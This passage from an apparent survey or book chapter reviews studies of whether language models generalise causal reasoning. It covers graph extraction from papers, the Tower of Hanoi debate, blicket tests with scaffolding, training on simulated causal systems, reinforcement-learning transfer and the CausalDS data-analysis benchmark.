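Size matters much less when models read a causal graph from text. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. The diagrams have 5 to 140 variables, with an average of 25. A model is given the paper without its diagram, along with the number of variables to include, and tries to reconstruct the graph. Another language model judges how well the result matches the original.

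All ten models did fairly badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 score of 0.535, but it did about as well on the quarter of papers with the most variables as on the quarter with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored 0.02 lower on the largest graphs, differences well within chance. Scores fell more for weaker models, by 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 for Qwen2.5 32B.

Explicitness, which Saklad and colleagues define as the share of a graph's variables that the text mentions directly or indirectly, made a much bigger difference. Scores for the least explicit papers were about half those for the most explicit. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can hardly name a variable that the paper never mentions. The measure also doesn't show whether the text states the causal links between the variables, so the result reflects missing information as much as reasoning.

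Giving models the correct names of all the variables barely helped the best ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.551 with the names, although the scoring method was different. Many of the supposed mistakes may also be reasonable readings of the text. Between 85% and 90% of the arrows models drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the published diagram, which reflects one research team's choice of what to include.

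The scoring method explains some of the contrast with the laboratory experiments. F1 gives credit for each part of the graph that a model gets right, so a large graph doesn't automatically lower the score. If Saklad and colleagues had required a perfect graph, models would probably have failed on nearly every paper, and most often on those with large graphs.

But *CausaLab*'s graph scores also give partial credit, and they still fell steeply as systems grew. The more important difference is probably how much identifying one arrow depends on knowing the others. A reader can often learn from one paragraph that drought reduces the harvest, without understanding the rest of the graph. Someone experimenting on a hidden system can't tell whether temperature affects frequency directly until they have worked out what else temperature changes, and each additional variable adds another indirect route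 to check.

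## Whether success on one causal task shows a general ability

Claude Opus 4.5 reconstructed large published causal graphs about as well as small ones, while GPT-5.2's graphs got steadily worse as the hidden systems in *CausaLab* grew. Both tasks require a model to produce a causal graph, but a model can evidently do well at one without doing as well at the other.

A causal ability is general if it survives changes that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the method:

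- **Wording.** The model still succeeds when the variables have other names, or when the problem arrives as a story instead of a list of equations.
- **Size.** It still succeeds with more variables, as long as the same method applies.
- **Kind of rule.** It still succeeds when the machine follows AND instead of OR, misfires now and then, or starts to behave differently halfway through.

Generality in this sense is a matter of degree and differs from accuracy. A model that scores 60% on every version of a problem has a more general ability than one that scores 95% on the familiar version and 40% on the others.

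### When accuracy collapses on larger problems

Problem size is the hardest of these to interpret, because even someone who fully understands a method makes more slips on a longer problem. The best-known argument that uses problem size to judge generality is about puzzles rather than causal reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of N discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

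The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, did well on small puzzles and failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, their reasoning started to get shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

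The argument assumes that a model with a general method could apply it at any size. But slips add up over many moves, so even a very accurate model's chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.5% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% |

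A model that follows the right method for the Tower of Hanoi with 99.5% accuracy on each move would seem to collapse between seven and ten discs. Giving it the algorithm wouldn't help, because it already has the algorithm and only makes mistakes in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a task that required only execution.

Alex Lawsen made two other objections in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was that the full list of moves for a large tower doesn't fit within the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one. The programs are good evidence that the models knew the method, though it appears in many textbooks. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the models' failures. Accuracy had already collapsed by ten discs, and even the solution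 for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, which is within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed.

Lawsen also objected to the scoring of a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with a member of another pair unless their own partner is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues wrongly counted those cases as failures. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, while it solved the 31-move tower almost every time. Neither the output limit nor the length of the solution can explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen far fewer examples of the river puzzle. The contrast between the two puzzles is better evidence of a narrow ability than the collapse is.

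In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. The models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. More pairs don't necessarily make the puzzle harder, because if the boat holds four people, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their partner.

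It is therefore reasonable to infer from a collapse in accuracy that a model lacks a general ability only if every problem is solvable within the limits, the method stays the same as the problem grows, and accuracy falls faster than the model's slips on small problems would predict. *CausaLab* comes closer to these conditions than the puzzles, because its largest systems left plenty of adjustments to spare and simple slips can't explain most of GPT-5.2's errors there. But a model that still solves 64% of the largest systems clearly has some method that works on them. Similarly, we would still say that someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head but not six-digit ones knows how to multiply.

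Success on a large problem can mislead too, as GPT-5.2's correct predictions from incomplete graphs showed.

### From two rules to other kinds of rule

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a paper by researchers at the agent software company Amigo AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on standard blicket tests. It named the right blickets and the right rule in every game, whether the rule was AND or OR. The prompt described both rules, whereas the models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested had to come up with AND themselves.

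The researchers then changed the machine in three ways that the prompt didn't mention. In the first, the machine starts with an AND rule, so it activates when objects A and B are used together. After a set number of successful activations, the rule changes without notice, and A and B together no longer activate it. In the easier version of this change, another object activates the machine alone, and in the harder version, the machine needs three objects together.

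They also tested whether extra structure around the model would help. One addition was a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, weigh the hypotheses, and verify. The other was a set of monitors, in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, regularly scored from 0 to 10 how well recent events matched a description, such as a rule failing after several successful trials. If the score reached 6, the software added a new stage to the plan and sent the model a notice that the rule seemed to have changed.

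| Correct answers | Model alone | With the plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier version, all games in which the rule changed | 79 of 93 (85%) | 74 of 99 (75%) | 94 of 106 (89%) |
| Easier version, only games in which the machine lit up again | 79 of 81 (98%) | 74 of 75 (99%) | 94 of 96 (98%) |
| Harder version, all games in which the rule changed | 22 of 37 (59%) | 31 of 47 (66%) | 41 of 46 (89%) |
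| Harder version, only games in which the machine lit up again | 22 of 30 (73%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 41 of 43 (95%) |

The researchers base their main conclusion on the games in which the machine lit up again after the change. They consider the other games unfair, because a model that stops right after the change can't have seen any evidence of it. In the games they count, the plan accounts for 94% of the improvement in the harder version, and the monitors add almost nothing.

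But a machine that stays dark is also evidence. A model could see A and B fail after the change, ignore this and submit the old answer, and the researchers would still exclude the game. This probably happened fairly often. Adding the monitors cut the number of excluded games in the harder version from 14 to 3, and a monitor that looks for a broken rule would seldom react unless something had gone wrong. When we include the excluded games, the plan's own contribution shrinks to 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and most of the improvement appears when the monitors are added.

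The model adapted well without help in the easier version, but less reliably when it had to find three new blickets. In all eight wrong answers it gave after the machine lit up again, it named all five objects as blickets. This was unexpected, because a model with a disjunctive bias would tend to leave blickets out. The errors look more like a failure to narrow down a combination that worked.

The monitors' success isn't strong evidence that the model itself has a general ability, because people wrote the notice with instructions on what to consider. The researchers argue that structure can provide what larger models can't, but they tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player, so they have no comparison with a larger model.

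In the second variation, the right pair lights the machine only 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 77% of games, both alone and with the plan, and in 73% with the plan and monitors. The relevant monitor reacted in 77% of the games, so recognizing the randomness wasn't the main obstacle. The model also had to respond by repeating tests. The right pair fails to light the machine three times in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a few repetitions would usually have been enough to distinguish it from a wrong pair.

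In the third, A followed by B lights the machine but B followed by A doesn't. With four objects, the model solved 20% of games alone and 30% with the plan and monitors, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier run with five objects, the model solved nearly every game, so something other than the number of objects must have made the later games harder. This doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that order is trivial to discover with few objects and almost impossible with more.

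### Training on simulated causal systems

Another test of generality is whether training a model on one kind of causal problem improves its performance on other kinds. If it does, the problems probably share a skill. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained two models on number rules, only the larger one clearly improved on blickets. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small model on a much wider range of causal systems.

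They needed many systems with known answers, and had language models write each one as a short Python program. Asking for a large system all at once was unreliable. When GPT-5 tried to write a connected system of 20 variables in one go, only half of its 100 attempts were valid, and most of the failures had the wrong number of variables. *CauSim* instead grows a system one variable at a time:

1. The language model writes a program with a single variable.
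2. It reads a summary of the current system and names a new variable, its direct causes and its direct effects, without writing any code.
3. It writes the equation for the new variable and updates the equations of the variables it affects. It doesn't see the rest of the program.
4. An ordinary program checks that the system has no loops, that its parts are connected and that it runs. If a check fails, the language model tries again.

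Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system is large enough. Because the result is a working program, a computer can answer any question about it. Suppose A = 2 × u and B = A + v, where u and v are outside influences, and we observe that A is 4 and B is 7. To find what B would have been if A had been 10, the computer works out that v is 3, then sets A to 10 and adds the same v to get 13.

The main model that Astorga and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. It received a whole program whose variables had meaningless four-letter names and answered questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The researchers trained it only on its own correct solutions, starting with systems of two variables and working up to eight. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable in question.

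| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names, in code (as in training) | 15% | 39% |
| Medical terms, in code | 18% | 31% |
| Medical terms, in ordinary language | 12% | 31% |
| School maths problems, in code | 33% | 40% |
| School maths problems, in words, with some facts missing | 14% | 19% |
| Asia, a published probability network | 4% | 16% |
| Cancer, another such network | 7% | 12% |
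| Survey, another such network | 1% | 6% |

The gains carried over to every test, though most were smaller than on the kind of problem the model was trained on. On medical problems in ordinary language, training on code helped more than training on ordinary language (31% against 19%). Training on code first and ordinary language second gave the best result, 34%.

The improvement also extended slightly to problems larger than those used in training. On medical problems in ordinary language with ten variables, accuracy rose from 2% to 16%, still far below the trained model's 54% with a single variable.

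Some of the gain probably came from something other than better causal reasoning. The untrained model got only 31% of the medical questions about one-variable systems right. These systems have no links between variables to reason about, so the model must have been misreading the equation, the question or the required answer format. GPT-5.5 scored only 45% on the programs with meaningless names, 6 points above the trained 3-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that the test requires something besides causal reasoning. On medical programs, where the small model had no practice, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and the small model scored 31%.

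The model's gains on the school maths problems in code were also uneven, so they don't show a general improvement in causal reasoning. Accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 23% to 36%, a gain of more than three standard errors. Accuracy on intervention questions rose from 14% to 16%, which could easily be chance.

Variety in the rules seems to matter. Astorga and colleagues also trained the model on randomly generated systems that used only OR rules, and separately on ones that used only XOR rules. Averaged over the maths problems and the three networks, accuracy on counterfactual questions was 11% before training, 11% after training on OR rules, 12% after XOR rules and 18% after the systems that a language model wrote. Most of the difference came from the Asia network, which had only 100 questions, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

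All of these problems state how the system works, so the training teaches a model to work out the consequences of a known mechanism. In a blicket test, the model must also discover the mechanism. Astorga and colleagues warn that better answers don't prove that a model represents causes internally, since it may have learned shortcuts that work across these tests.

### Reinforcement learning and the model's starting point

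The training method may affect how well a model's skill on one causal task transfers to others. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it tries to solve problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions, using counterfactual questions about computer code. Models trained with reinforcement learning also improved on counterfactual maths problems in ordinary language, at every size tested, while models trained on worked solutions consistently failed to transfer the skill. In *CauSim*, a fine-tuned model did transfer the skill from code to language, but it was trained on its own correct solutions, which makes the method closer to reinforcement learning than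 to copying a teacher's solutions.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports a more mixed result. Its questions ask for probabilities in a causal graph. They vary in level (association, intervention or counterfactual) and in how much of the graph the answer depends on. In the gas grill example, someone who wants to know how the knob affects the flame can ignore whether there is meat on the grill, so only five of the seven variables matter.

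The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions from one of three levels, then tested them on all three. Reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, both within a level and across levels, but only for some combinations of model size and training level. Reinforcement learning worked when the model was reasonably competent at the questions before training.

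Starting competence should matter because a model can learn only from attempts that earn a reward. *Executable Counterfactuals* used 24 attempts per question. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will get at least one of 24 attempts right on 92% of questions (1 − 0.9²⁴). At a success rate of 1%, that falls to 21%, so the model learns nothing from most questions.

Size could therefore help generality indirectly, since a larger model is more likely to be good enough at the start to benefit. This would also fit the result with number rules and blickets. But size may not be necessary, because starting with easier problems can have the same effect. *CauSim*'s student model did better when it worked up from two variables to eight than when it practised only on systems with eight.

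### Causal analysis with imperfect data

Most of the tests so far isolate one skill. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) combines several in tasks that resemble a data analyst's work. Each case has a hidden structural causal model, a table of data generated from it, and a story that describes the causal links in a realistic setting. The language model can run code on the data but can't do experiments. It may have to decide whether a causal effect can be worked out, estimate it, give a range of uncertainty, or predict new outcomes.

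Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the model should decline to answer them. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and unmeasured soil type affects both irrigation and erosion. Suppose 40% of farmers irrigate only if they get the subsidy, and irrigation adds 2 tons of erosion per hectare on their land. The other 60% always irrigate. Nobody sees their land without irrigation, so the data would look the same whether irrigation adds nothing there or 5 tons per hectare, and the average effect across all farmers could be 0.8 tons or 3.8.

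The freckles question in CLadder had a similar structure, with the drug assignment in place of the subsidy, but its expected answer came from dividing one difference by another. That calculation gives the average effect for everyone only under a further assumption, such as that the drug affects everyone equally. A model that has learned the calculation without the assumption will answer the CLadder question correctly but make a mistake on the *CausalDS* one. The most common reasoning error in *CausalDS* was claiming that an effect can be worked out when it can't, and it usually involved this kind of graph.

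To vary the difficulty, Leban and colleagues replaced some variables with several noisy measurements and gave the true values for only a small part of the data. This makes the numbers harder to estimate without changing the causal question. They tested twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. The table shows seven of the models. Error is the distance between the estimated and true effects, divided by one plus the size of the true effect, so an estimate of 3 for a true effect of 2 has an error of 0.33.

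| Model | Realistic exam: answers right | Realistic exam: right about abstaining | Hard exam: answers right | Hard exam: right about abstaining | Median error, mild noise | Median error, severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
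| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 82% | 67% | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 64% | 73% | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 29% | 70% | 35% | 0.22 | 3.34 |

(The columns for answers cover questions with a single right answer, such as whether an effect is positive, and leave out cases where the model declined. The error columns are from the hard exam. Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam suffer from safety filters that blocked some tasks.)

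Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but abstaining when a question was unanswerable was much harder. On the realistic exam, most of the models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly also answered about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the exception on both exams.

The type of question mattered less than the noise. In earlier studies, models did worst on counterfactuals. Here, intervention and counterfactual questions were about equally hard on the hard exam. Counterfactuals were the easiest group on the realistic exam, partly because many of them only required the model to say whether the quantity could be worked out. A model's score on "counterfactual reasoning" therefore depends heavily on what the test requires the model to do with the counterfactual.

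Changing the story and the variable names while keeping everything else the same had little effect on the results, unlike the placeholder names in *Caliper*. However, the two tests used different models, and only the first kept meaningful words that a model could use.

The models that were best at one task often weren't the best at the others, though we would expect them to be if one general ability lay behind all these tasks. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest pass rate on the realistic exam but came eleventh of twelve overall, because some of its estimates were far off. GPT-6 Astra came first on the realistic exam and fourth on the hard one. With only twelve models, most of them strong, rankings can differ by chance, but a gap as large as GPT-5.5's suggests that reasoning about a graph and estimating an effect from noisy data are partly separate skills.

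Every model did worst on uncertainty ranges. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the models' ranges did so less often on both exams. In about three quarters of the misses, the range was centred in roughly the right place but was too narrow.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks also gave different results. On the realistic exam, Kimi K2.6 got 91% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions right in at least one of three runs, but only 62% in all three. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 100% and 94%. When Leban and colleagues ran three of the models ten times each on a smaller set, the models had similar best attempts but differed in their worst. Most of the variation came from the uncertainty ranges and decisions about whether to abstain.
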